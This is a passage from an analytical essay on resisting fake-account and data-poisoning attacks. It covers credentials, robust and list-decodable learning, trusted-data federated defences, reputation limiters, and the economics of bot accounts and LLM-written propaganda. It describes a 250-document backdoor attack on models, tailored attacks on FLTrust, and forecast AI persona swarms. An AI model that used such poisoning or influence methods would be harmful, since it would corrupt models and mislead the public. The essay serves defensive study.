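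The issuer itself may be the most dangerous attacker, since it can create credentials for people who don't exist. It is the trusted authority that Douceur thought large systems needed, and the scheme depends on its honesty. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and competition between issuers. Competition protects users from a single powerful issuer, but if a site accepts ten issuers, one corrupt issuer can still flood it with false credentials.

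### Verified people with AI agents

A credential holder may also let an AI agent run the account. World has announced a feature that lets people delegate their World ID to an agent that acts for them online. The credential then shows that a person is answerable for the account, but not that a person wrote its posts.

Adler and colleagues accept that some people will secretly hand over a verified account, but reply that each person can hand over only one or a few. A liar with a single account can't create others to back him up. This is a good answer when every account has equal influence on a model, but a much weaker one when accounts that post more have more influence.

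One verified person could carry out the backdoor attack that Souly and colleagues achieved with 250 documents, unless the service also limited how much each credential could contribute. With a limit of one document per credential per day, a lone attacker would need 250 days, or 250 accomplices to finish in one day.

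## The view that learning can do without an honest majority

Credentials and detectors try to keep attackers below half of the accounts. Another response is to study what a learner can still do when attackers hold well over half. An attacker who submits a shifted copy of the honest data defeats a learner only if the learner must return a single answer and has no information beyond the submitted data. Charikar and colleagues relaxed each condition, by letting the learner return several answers or by giving it a few data points known to be honest.

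### A short list of answers

In *list-decodable learning*, an algorithm returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one lies within a stated distance of the truth. The list usually needs about 1/α answers, where α = 1 − ε is the honest fraction.

Suppose 100 accounts rate a film and the site knows that 20 of them are honest, so α is 0.2. The ratings form five groups of 20, centred on 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, all with the same small spread. One group is honest and an attacker wrote the other four. Any of the five could be the honest one, so an algorithm that must give a single answer can only guess, with a one in five chance of being right. If it may give several answers, it can return all five centres, one of which is correct.

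The attacker can't lengthen the list of answers by splitting 80 fake accounts into smaller groups. If he makes eight groups of ten, the site can ignore them because each is too small to be the 20 honest accounts. A group has to be as large as the honest one to pass for it, and there is room for only 1/α groups of that size, where α is the fraction of accounts that are honest. With f fake accounts and h honest ones, the list has about 1 + f/h answers. More fakes make the list longer, but the method doesn't suddenly fail, unlike the median, which does when half the accounts are fake.

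It is easy to see groups of ratings on a line, but much harder when each data point is a long vector. If the honest data has standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, a typical honest point lies about σ√d from the honest mean, so even honest points are far apart. Charikar and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can nevertheless return about 1/α candidates, one of which is within roughly

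σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the honest mean. They assume that the variance is at most σ² in every direction and that there are at least d/α data points. The error doesn't depend on d. With 10,000 dimensions, σ equal to 1 and α equal to 0.2, a typical honest point is 100 away from the mean, but the best candidate is about 3.4 away, if we ignore the constant factor in the bound. When at least 51% of the data is honest, one candidate is enough.

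The algorithm first gives every data point its own estimate of the mean. It fits each estimate to its point as closely as possible while keeping all the estimates within a small ellipse. Fake points can affect the honest points' estimates only by changing the shape of the ellipse. Any that stretch it noticeably must be outliers, so the algorithm can remove them, and the rest do little harm. The algorithm then sorts the estimates into clusters and repeats the process within each cluster, which leaves one candidate per cluster.

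### A few trusted points

A film site can't publish five different ratings for the same film. In *semi-verified learning*, the learner also has a few data points verified to come from the honest distribution. In the example, a single verified rating of 3.6 is enough to pick the group centred on 3.5.

The site needs about log m verified points to choose among m candidates, which favours the defender. An attacker who wants to double that number has to square the length of the list, for example from 10 candidates to 100, by raising the number of fake accounts per honest account from 9 to 99.

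Verified points are also much more useful in combination with the untrusted data than alone. The average of k verified points typically misses the mean by σ√(d/k). With 10,000 dimensions, a learner would need about 870 verified points to get within 3.4 of the mean by averaging them, but only a handful to choose among five candidates. The advantage disappears when honest data is very rare. If only one point in a thousand is honest, the best candidate may be 87 away, and averaging just two verified points would do better. (These comparisons ignore constant factors.)

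### When most reviewers are attackers

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, studied reviewers who answer yes-or-no questions about products. Each reviewer judges r of the n products, chosen at random. The learner also knows the true answers for some randomly chosen products, and the number of true answers it needs doesn't grow with n.

Suppose each reviewer judges two products, and 30% of reviewers are honest and make no mistakes. Each pair of products has four possible answers, from yes-yes to no-no. The correct one gets at least 30% of the reviews for that pair, so at least one of the others gets less than 25%. The learner can rule that one out, because the correct answer can't be so rare. Once the learner has done this for every pair, only a limited number of substantially different solutions remain, and the verified products show which is right. If only 25% of reviewers were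 honest, attackers could make all four answers equally common, and the reviews would contain no information.

In general, the honest fraction must exceed 1/(2 − 2p)^r, where p is the chance that an honest reviewer misjudges a product and r is the number of products each reviewer judges. If each reviewer judges ten products and honest reviewers never err, one honest reviewer in 1,000 is enough. If honest reviewers err 10% of the time, the threshold rises to one in 357.

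These thresholds require roughly n^r reviewers. With 1,000 products, that is a million reviewers if each judges two products, but 10³⁰ if each judges ten. The number of verified products needed also grows quickly with r. Meister and Valiant's fast algorithm requires more than a million when r is 10. A different method requires far fewer, but its running time appears to grow as n^r. The result is therefore more realistic when each reviewer judges two or three products, and it still tolerates almost 75% or 87.5% attackers, respectively.

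*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) studies how to train a classifier on data labeled by crowd workers. A majority of these workers can be wrong even without an attack. Zeng and Shen cite a finding that more than 60% of respondents confidently endorsed the false claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Their method occasionally asks a trusted source for the correct label and uses it to remove unreliable workers.

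Suppose 80% of the workers are attackers and the honest 20% are wrong at most 1% of the time. If more than 80.2% of workers agree on a label, the label must be correct, because the attackers and the few honest workers who err can't form such a large majority. If fewer agree, at least 19.8% of workers are wrong, whichever side is right. The learner then asks the trusted source for the correct label and removes everyone who gave the wrong one. An attacker must give correct labels or risk removal. With 100 workers, about five such tests would leave an honest majority.

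Neither the number of trusted answers nor the number of workers who must label each item grows with the size of the dataset. But the honest workers' error rate has to be below α/16, or 1.25% when α is 0.2. The removals also have to last, because if a removed worker can return at once under a new name, the attacker pays only the price of another account.

### More accurate lists

Even the best answer on a list may not be very accurate. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) asked whether a longer list could contain a better answer. They assumed that honest data comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Earlier efficient algorithms had errors of at least about √log(1/α) in this setting, and no algorithm can do better if its list grows only polynomially in 1/α.

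They prove that a list of length

L = exp(C log²(1/α)/t²)

can contain an answer within any small distance t of the truth, where C is a constant. They also prove that no algorithm can manage with a substantially smaller exponent. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The table shows what this means for α = 0.25 and a million dimensions, with all unknown constants set to 1. The last column gives the number of trusted points a learner would need if it had no other data.

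| Target error | Length of list | Trusted points to choose from it | Trusted points without other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 31 | 4 million |
| 0.25 | 2 × 10¹³ | 490 | 16 million |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁸³ | 19,000 | 100 million |

This greatly reduces the trusted data needed, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. Chen and colleagues correctly describe its running time as polynomial when α and t are fixed, but the power of d is proportional to log L. At a target error of 0.5, it would take about 10⁴⁶ steps, even ignoring another term that grows much faster. It would also need more than 10⁹⁰⁰ data points. The result therefore shows only what is possible in principle and how long the list must be.

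### Trusted data in federated learning

Some federated learning methods apply the same idea more simply. The server keeps a small trusted dataset and uses it to evaluate the updates that clients send.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, had the server test each update on a few examples. If u is the update, γ the learning rate and ρ a small constant, its score is

(loss before the update) − (loss after moving by γu) − ρ‖u‖².

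The loss measures how wrong the model is on the server's examples, so an update scores well if it improves the model without being very large. The server discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. An attacker can still get an update accepted, but only if it appears to help at least as much as some honest update. The theory requires just one honest worker, although b must be at least the number of attackers.

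On CIFAR10, Zeno kept learning when 12 of the 20 workers were faulty, while averaging, the median and Krum did much worse. When the faulty workers sent reversed gradients, training failed completely with every method except Zeno, which still learned more slowly than training without faults. The server scored each round's updates on only four images, but it drew new ones every round, after the updates had arrived, from the same distribution as the training data. In the experiment where workers held different data, the server had access to the whole dataset. That is reasonable when a company distributes its own data among computers, but not when the data is on phones and the server can't see it.

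In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) gave the server a fixed, trusted "root dataset" of 100 examples. In each round, the server computes its own update from this dataset. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's, or 0 if the similarity is negative. The server then rescales every client's update to the length of the server's update and averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score. Two of the team later designed MPAF, the attack with fake clients.

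The number of fake clients still matters under FLTrust. Suppose ten honest clients each have a similarity of 0.5 to the server's update. If 90 attackers send updates that point the opposite way, they all get a weight of 0, and the result is the average of the honest updates. But the attackers can choose updates with a similarity of 0.1 that point mostly sideways, in a direction that harms the model. Their total weight is then 9, against 5 for the honest clients. They can't push the model directly backwards, but they halve its progress in the server's direction and add a sideways push of about 64% of the length of the server's update.

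Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, with attackers who knew everything about the system. On CIFAR10, with 20 attackers among 100 clients, the worst attack raised FLTrust's error rate from 18% to 20%. The same set of attacks raised the error rate to 72% for the trimmed mean, 82% for the median and 90% for Krum.

On handwritten digits, FLTrust kept its error rate close to that of ordinary training with up to 90% attackers, and backdoors almost never worked even with 95%. Attacks tailored to FLTrust lowered the share of attackers it could tolerate on most datasets, to about 60% on CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST and 40% on data from smartphone motion sensors. (For tailored attacks on digits, the paper gives a limit of 90% in one place and "over 40%" in another.) To make up 60% of clients, an attacker needs 1.5 fakes for every honest client, so FLTrust makes attacks more expensive than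 a rule that fails at one half does, but not by much in the worst case.

The honest clients' updates still improve the model a lot. A model trained on the 100 trusted digits alone had an error rate of 21%, while FLTrust, which also used the clients' updates, had one of 5% when there was no attack.

FLTrust also has a proven error bound that holds for any number of attackers, but the bound is weak. It grows roughly as √(d/k), where d is the number of parameters and k the size of the root dataset, and adding honest clients doesn't reduce it. With a million parameters and 100 trusted examples, this factor is 100. The proof also assumes a convex problem and identically distributed data, so the evidence for FLTrust is mainly experimental.

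Later methods try to use less trusted data or tolerate more attackers. *FedGuard* (2025) claims to work with a very high share of malicious clients and very different data on each client, while using much less trusted data than FLTrust. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only an honest server with trusted data and one honest client, and the server doesn't have to know the number of attackers. They report much better results than the mean, median, trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum. None of those rules uses trusted data, so the comparison mostly shows the value of having some.

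*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) keeps FLTrust's requirements but uses the trusted data to compute a reference direction and modifies clients' updates based on it. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) reports significant gains with a high share of attackers, even when the server's dataset is small and differs from the clients' data.

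### Who chooses the trusted data

Trusted data doesn't have to cost much. Cao and colleagues note that a company can ask employees to produce 100 examples, and that Google has its staff type on Gboard for a similar purpose. But they accept that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons these examples or the company collects them from the internet. An attacker who can poison the examples doesn't need fake accounts.

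Others doubt that clean data is easy to get. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) calls it difficult to obtain in large distributed systems. *FL-OA* (2026) argues that needing a clean dataset on the server limits real-world use, and proposes outsourcing the audit of updates. Its proposal builds on a design in which a third party holds the trusted data, so the server has to trust that party instead.

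For questions of opinion, there may be no neutral way to choose the trusted raters. Meister and Valiant give the example of a company that wants to know what full-time students like. It hires a few students to judge some products, and the algorithm extracts students' preferences from a large, unlabelled collection of reviews. The algorithm treats everybody else as it would treat attackers. If a film site's trusted raters were all students, the site would learn what students think and discard the opinions of other honest viewers.

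### Groups that the trusted data misses

In FLTrust's experiments, Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 trusted images from a single category, with 20% attackers. The table shows how much this can matter by giving error rates without an attack and under the attack tailored to FLTrust.

| Share from one category | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack | CIFAR10, no attack | CIFAR10, attack |
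|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate imbalance does little harm, but a severe one can ruin the model even without an attack. At 60%, the CIFAR10 model still seems to work well in normal use, so an operator might not discover the weakness until somebody exploits it.

Average error rates can also hide harm to small groups. If a group's updates are at right angles to the server's, its members get a trust score of 0, just like attackers. A random sample of 100 examples has a 13% chance of containing nothing from a group that makes up 2% of users, and a 37% chance for a group of 1%. Some topics are much rarer. A trusted dataset that covers a whole language is unlikely to contain anything about the mayor of one small town, so it can't help a model choose between true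 and false claims about her.

Trusted data is also unlikely to expose a backdoor unless it contains the trigger. FLTrust did keep the success rate of backdoors below 4% on all six datasets when 20% of participants were attackers. But those attackers relied on greatly enlarged updates, which FLTrust shrinks, so the tests are weaker evidence about attackers who keep their updates at a normal length.

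### Language data and large systems

The theory of list-decodable learning fits language data poorly because it assumes that honest data comes from a single distribution, whereas people write about different things and disagree. If honest users fall into several camps, the list may contain a candidate for each camp, with no way to tell from the list which candidates come from real people.

The general method of Charikar and colleagues also requires convex problems, which rules out training neural networks. Even for linear classification, which is convex, they describe their bound as essentially vacuous, because a classifier that has learned nothing satisfies it.

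The amount of data is another obstacle. Their result for means requires at least d/α data points. If each user supplies one vector and 20% of users are honest, a billion users are enough for a model with 200 million parameters, but a model with a trillion parameters would need five trillion. A practical method might work with fewer users, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

The experiments are also small. Xie and colleagues used 20 workers, Cao and colleagues used at most 400 clients, and the largest model in either set was a modest image classifier. Developers adjust large language models with curated data, but they don't use that data to choose which contributors the models learn from, so this practice isn't a larger test of the idea.

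## The view that new accounts should start with little influence

FLTrust scores each update using examples that the operator chose in advance. A platform can also judge accounts by their record. If a new account starts with almost no influence and gains more only by being useful, an attacker who opens a million accounts still has little influence at first.

Researchers on recommendation systems have developed this idea the furthest, partly because fake accounts can easily outvote honest users in such systems. Yu, Shi and colleagues point out in *DSybil* (2009) that perhaps 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any one item, so a small minority of all accounts can outvote them.

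### The influence limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises the *influence limiter*, an algorithm the pair had introduced a year earlier. The algorithm keeps a separate set of reputations for each person who receives recommendations.

Every account starts with a reputation of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will accept. Ratings of a film arrive one at a time, and each changes the system's prediction of whether a user, Alice, will like it. The rater's reputation limits the size of that change. When Alice later rates the film, the system raises each earlier rater's reputation by the amount their rating reduced the prediction's error, or lowers it by the amount their rating increased the error.

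A simplified version shows why this limits the damage. Let the prediction p be the estimated probability that Alice will like the film, and let the error be the squared distance between p and the outcome (1 if she likes it, 0 if not). An account with reputation R that suggests q moves the prediction to

(1 − R)p + Rq,

or all the way to q once R reaches 1. Because squared error is convex, the new error is at most (1 − R) times the error at p plus R times the error at q. No error exceeds 1, so the rating can add at most R. Reputation therefore never falls below zero, and the harm an account does can exceed the good it does by at most its starting c/n. For n fakes together, the limit is c.

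Suppose n is one million and c is 1. If a million fakes all lie, they add at most 1 to Alice's total error over all the films she ever rates. An error of 1 is the difference between a perfect prediction and a completely wrong one. Under the median, the same million fakes would decide every film's score. If the attacker uses ten million fakes, the limit rises to 10.

Fake accounts can't get around this by cooperating. If one spoils a prediction and another repairs it, the first loses the reputation that the second gains. A fake account that repeats what others have already said doesn't change the prediction, so it gains no reputation. And if the prediction for a film starts at 0.5, there is only 0.25 of error to remove, however many accounts rate it.

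### What honest newcomers lose

An honest newcomer also starts with a reputation of c/n. Suppose she always knows what Alice will like, and the prediction is 0.5 whenever she rates a film. With full influence, each of her ratings would remove 0.25 of error. With a small reputation R, each rating removes only about R/2 of error, so her reputation grows by about half with each rating. The table uses the simplified version with c = 1.

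| Fakes to withstand | Correct ratings needed for full influence | Error she could have removed but didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 3.5 |
| 1 million | 36 | 7.8 |
| 1 billion | 53 | 12.1 |

Protecting against a thousand times as many fakes requires another 17 ratings from each honest rater. That is a small burden for someone who rates films every day, but someone who rates three a year would need 12 years to reach full influence in a system built for a million fakes. Only ratings of films that Alice also rates count.

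Resnick and Sami prove that the information the limiter discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). They also prove that any algorithm with the same protection must discard this much in the worst case, up to a constant factor. That proof uses fakes that rate at random. If a million accounts guess yes or no by coin toss, about one of them will get its first 20 answers right, so an honest rater with 20 correct answers looks just like the luckiest fake.

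Therefore, no useful system can withstand unlimited fakes, because it would have to ignore everybody. The operator has to choose n in advance, as Krum's operator has to choose f. A wrong guess does less harm here, though, because the damage grows in proportion to the number of fakes instead of becoming unlimited. A cautious guess is also practical, because what the system gives up for it grows only logarithmically with n.

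### Ten billion fake votes

DSybil also learns separately for each user whom to trust, but Yu and colleagues designed it for sites such as Digg, where users voted for news stories they liked. It treats each story as either good or bad for Alice and counts only votes in favour. All accounts start with no trust. A story is *overwhelming* if its voters' trust adds up to at least 1 (the scale is arbitrary).

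If there are overwhelming stories, DSybil recommends one of them, and otherwise it picks a story at random. What happens next depends on Alice:

- If she dislikes the story, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If she likes it and it was not overwhelming, voters who had no trust share 0.5 equally, and then the trust of all its voters doubles.
- If she likes it and it was overwhelming, nothing changes.

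The last rule stops fakes from earning trust by voting for stories that were already popular with trusted voters. Without it, M fakes could vote for every good story until each had enough trust to get a bad story recommended by itself, for a total of M bad recommendations. A trial period doesn't help much. If an account must first vote for ten good stories, a fake can do so and then use its eleventh vote on a bad one.

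Suppose a user who shares Alice's taste gets his first trust at the same time as M fakes and W honest voters. He receives at least 0.5/(M + W), and trust can't exceed 2, so his trust can double at most about log₂(4(M + W)) times. That is 22 doublings with a million fakes and 36 with ten billion. By then his vote alone makes a story overwhelming. Fakes can also gain trust during this period, but they gain at most 1.5 units from each good story and lose at least 0.5 on each overwhelming bad one. The trust they gain from one good story is therefore used up after at most three overwhelming bad ones.

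Alice's total loss also depends on how many like-minded users it takes to cover most of the good stories. Suppose half of the stories are good and five like-minded users have together voted for 60% of those. Alice can then expect at most about 730 bad recommendations over her whole time on the site if up to a million fakes vote on each story, and 1,200 if up to ten billion do. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than this logarithmic growth in the number of fakes.

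They tested the assumption about like-minded users on a year of Digg votes, cast by nearly 500,000 users on 36,000 stories. They assumed that a random 1% of users shared Alice's taste, added one bad story for every real one, and had her read 20 stories a day. An average story had 1,239 honest votes. They calculated that if attackers cast up to ten billion fake votes on each story, at most about 12% of her recommendations would be bad. The figure fell to about 6% if she had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% if she had used it for a month. Without an attack, it was 1.3%.

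The 12%, 6% and 4% are theoretical bounds calculated from honest votes, not measurements of a real attack. They also depend on a few people voting very often. If everyone on Digg had voted equally often, covering 60% of the stories would have taken at least 240 like-minded users instead of about five, and the bound would have exceeded the number of stories Alice read.

DSybil still needs a limit on how many fakes vote on each story. Yu and colleagues suggest that once the votes on a story pass a threshold such as a billion, every voting account should have to solve a one-minute computational puzzle each week. An attacker would then need a botnet of about a million computers to cast ten billion votes. Douceur objected to puzzles because an attacker with more computing power can create more identities, but this matters much less here, since ten times as many fakes add only three or four doublings.

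### A guarantee for every group

Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, studied a community whose members meet in pairs and decide whether to deal with each other. Both must agree, and each then learns only their own payoff. The paper's protocol guarantees any group of honest users nearly the payoff they would have received by always dealing with one another and never with outsiders. The guarantee holds for every such group at once, even when their tastes are incompatible. For example, it protects both fans of horror films and fans of documentaries without anyone having to decide which of them are the trusted raters.

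For each pair of users, the protocol keeps a probability that they should deal with each other, which starts at 1. After each meeting, a learning algorithm makes small adjustments that join some users and cut others apart. If a group were doing much worse than it could on its own, joining its members and cutting them off from outsiders would bring a large gain. The algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment of this kind, so no group can keep doing much worse than it could on its own.

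With N users, T meetings and payoffs of at most ρ, a group's total payoff falls short of the benchmark by at most about ρ∛(NT²). If k = T/N stays fixed as accounts are added, this bound is ρNk^(2/3), so each added account, honest or fake, raises it by ρk^(2/3).

This is a weak defence against cheap accounts. In Christiano's example, a user who does a favour loses 1, and the receiver sometimes benefits. Suppose the receiver gains 4 half of the time and nothing otherwise. Ignoring constant factors, the bound guarantees honest users a gain only after about 4,000 meetings per user if half of all accounts are honest, and after 64 million if a tenth are. The guarantee still holds when fewer than half of accounts are honest, but it stops being useful long before honest accounts become very rare.

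Some loss is unavoidable. Christiano proves that under any protocol the honest users may have to lose about ρ√k for each dishonest one to gather enough evidence to identify them. His protocol and the influence limiter differ in who bears the losses from uncertainty about newcomers. His protocol lets newcomers deal with everyone at once, so honest newcomers lose nothing at first, but every fake can do harm before it is identified. The limiter gives all newcomers almost no influence at first, which restricts fakes at the expense of honest newcomers. Christiano's protocol also needs a way to tie each message to an account, such as digital signatures, but this doesn't stop one person from having many accounts.

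### Votes with a bounded effect

For some questions, such as which videos a public platform should promote, nobody later reveals the right answer. A platform can still limit each account's effect directly. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) calls a voting rule *L-Lipschitz resilient* if removing one voter changes no item's score by more than L. Under such a rule, F fake accounts can move a score by at most F × L. Lê-Nguyên Hoang, a co-author of the paper, belongs to the association behind Tournesol, a volunteer project that scores online videos. Tournesol limits the effect of each vote and gives smaller voting rights to accounts that nobody has vouched for.

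The median isn't resilient in this sense, because a single fake can choose the score of an item that nobody else has rated. Allouah and colleagues replace it with a *quadratically regularised median*, the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|,

where θₙ is voter n's score. The sum by itself would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards 0, the neutral score, and each vote can overcome only a limited amount of that pull.

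On a scale from −4 to 4 with L = 0.1, the rule gives a film a score of 1 if ten honest people rate it 4. If eleven fake accounts then rate it −4, the median drops from 4 to −4, but the rule's score drops only to −0.1. With 1,000 honest ratings of 4, the score is 4, and the first 960 fakes don't move it.

Limiting each account's influence does not limit the total damage, however. Fifty fakes can bring the film with ten honest ratings down to −4. The limit also slows the effect of honest ratings, since the film needs 40 honest ratings of 4 before its score reaches 4.

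An account can have a fraction of a vote. If an account that nobody vouches for has a hundredth of a vote, an attacker needs 5,000 such accounts to have as many votes as those fifty. But accounts with full votes may vouch for fakes, which is the weakness Douceur found in vouching.

The complete algorithm, Mehestan, also corrects for differences in how people use the scale, by comparing voters who have scored the same items. Allouah and colleagues prove that it recovers preferences everyone shares if enough people score each item. For four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, with L = 0.1, their proof guarantees this with about 1,280 voters per item, and halving L doubles that number.

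They tested Mehestan on synthetic data with 150 voters and 300 items, where honest voters scored about 8% of the items. Setting L to 0.1 slightly reduced accuracy when there were no attackers and clearly improved it when there were. When honest votes were very sparse, a simpler rule did better. The attackers all submitted the same random scores, so the test shows little about fake accounts that choose their votes to do the most harm.

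### Fakes that behave well

A patient attacker can earn trust and then abuse it. Under the influence limiter, he must first do as much good as he later does harm, apart from the initial c. To turn 100 perfect predictions into completely wrong ones, his accounts must first remove about 100 units of error. At 0.25 per film, that takes at least 400 films, however many accounts he has.

DSybil's guarantee also covers attackers who behave well at first. Yu and colleagues simulated groups of fake accounts that voted for good stories for some days and then for bad ones. Five good days followed by one bad day did the most damage, but the losses stayed below the theoretical limit.

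The weakness in this defense of the limiter is that a fake may earn credit for ratings that honest raters were about to give. Yu and colleagues object to rewarding early votes because fakes can rush to vote first on items that will be popular anyway. In the simplified version above, a fake that is first to praise 36 obvious hits can reach full influence. Alice would have received those recommendations without the fake, so the later damage is a real loss to her, even though the fake's earlier credit offsets it in the limiter's accounting. Honest raters who arrive after the fake earn nothing because the prediction is already correct. Resnick and Sami also leave open attacks in which a rating does harm later by misleading the system about other items.

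This race is easier to win when automated activity is cheap. A program can rate every new film within seconds, and a language model may be good at guessing which films people will like. If each rating costs a tenth of a cent, 36 of them cost less than four cents. Reputation based on an account's age or number of posts gives almost no protection, because a program can run thousands of accounts that chat harmlessly for a year. Reputation for improving predictions protects better, because the total available doesn't grow with the number of accounts, but an automated attacker may take much of it before honest people have voted.

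All of this depends on later feedback that the fakes do not control. Alice's own ratings provide it for recommendations made to her. If a platform used the crowd's reactions instead, fakes could confirm one another's judgements. Such feedback is hardest to get for a language model that learns facts from posts. When an account makes a claim about the mayor of a small town, usually nobody later reports whether it was true, so an honest resident has no way to earn more influence than a fake.

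## What a fake account costs and what generative models changed

Most of the defences described so far raise the number of fake accounts an attacker needs, so their value depends on what each account costs. An attacker has to register an account, make it credible, run it, and replace it if the platform removes it. Language models have mainly lowered the cost of running accounts, which used to require paying people to write. They have also made accounts more believable, but registering an account usually still requires a phone number.

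### Registering an account

Most platforms send a code by text message to anyone who opens an account, so a person who wants a thousand accounts needs to receive a thousand codes. A grey market sells these verifications, using large collections of SIM cards and virtual phone numbers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, taken from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Platform prices are averaged over all countries, and country prices over all platforms.

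| Platform | Price | Country | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 | Russia | $0.08 |
| X | $0.10 | United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | United States | $0.26 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | Australia | $3.24 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |

Fake accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. Price differences between platforms may partly reflect how strictly each one checks new users. The Jerusalem Post quotes Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, as calling X "quite lax compared to others".

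Average prices can make accounts look cheaper than they are. According to its *Methodology*, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index weights each average by the number of verifications on offer, so large, cheap stocks pull the average down. The same page puts the typical price at about 50 cents. Some verifications also fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. If the buyer also pays for failures, a ten-cent verification costs 48 cents per working account with the first seller and 11 cents with the second. Even a working account may not last, since platforms also look at how new accounts behave.

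Fake account prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suggest that influence operations need local phone numbers on Telegram and WhatsApp because other users can see the number's country, whereas a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing. This is plausible, but the buyers can't be identified from the prices. The rises are also small, at about 11 cents on Telegram and 15 cents on WhatsApp.

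These prices follow the supply of SIM cards and the rules for buying them, so the researchers favour SIM regulation as a remedy. Language models have no obvious effect on either. The index provides no direct test of this, because its data begin in July 2024, when chatbots were already common. But the market existed before chatbots were common. A study by NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre, described an open trade in fictitious accounts around the time of the EU's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, and called manipulation "surprisingly cheap and easy".

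### Paying people to write

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated what propagandists pay for short posts. Job adverts and news reports about Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Drawing at random from these ranges gave an average of 44 cents per post. A language model could write the same post for between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

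In 2023 Musser thought that most campaigns would still have a person check each post. If w is the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α how many times faster checking is than writing, c the cost of generating a post and p the share of generated posts that are usable, then a usable post costs

(w/(αL) + c)/p.

Since c is tiny, the model saves money roughly when α is greater than 1/p. If checking is four times as fast as writing, for example, more than a quarter of the model's posts must be usable. Musser found that a model with 75% usable posts would save about $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, or 30 cents a post. The remaining cost is about 14 cents a post, nearly all of it for the person doing the checking, so most of any further saving would come from dropping the check.

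AI companies can try to raise these costs by monitoring for misuse and closing propagandists' accounts. Musser estimated that if every usable model were monitored, catching 4% of a propagandist's outputs would be enough to make him return to human writers. But if he can download an open model that is almost as good, monitoring adds at most about $740,000 to the cost of the ten-million-post campaign, or 7 cents a post.

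The estimates are rough because the wages come from a handful of sources about one country. Attackers could also copy text instead of paying people to write it or using a language model. According to a NATO study that the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index cites, ten euros bought 200 fake comments in 2022, or five cents each, so sellers were presumably not writing a new comment for every customer. Language models have made original text about as cheap as copied text. Musser notes that repeated text, stilted phrasing and mistranslated idioms have often exposed influence operations.

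### A propaganda site before and after

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers could tell because fragments of the instructions to the model sometimes appeared in the published text. One article, for example, ended with a note that its tone was critical of American support for the war in Ukraine.

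The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period. It also drew on more sources, including Russian state media in translation, and covered a wider range of topics. To test whether quality suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets persuaded readers. The earlier articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

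The study is good evidence that an operation can publish more without losing readers' trust. It is weaker evidence about cost, because the operator's spending is unknown and copying an article was already almost free. Other things may have changed at the site at the same time. The study also covered a single website with invented journalists, not a network of accounts that have to talk to other people.

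### Thousands of personas

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect the next step to be networks of AI agents that need almost no human supervision. Each agent would have a persistent identity and memory. The agents would pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to the responses they get, and work across several platforms.

Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues write that one adversary "could operate thousands of AI personas" and that swarms "may" run millions of small experiments to find out which messages work. They describe their claims about harms to democracy as conditional. They treat other developments as established, such as deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and language models' ability to shift people's beliefs in laboratory settings.

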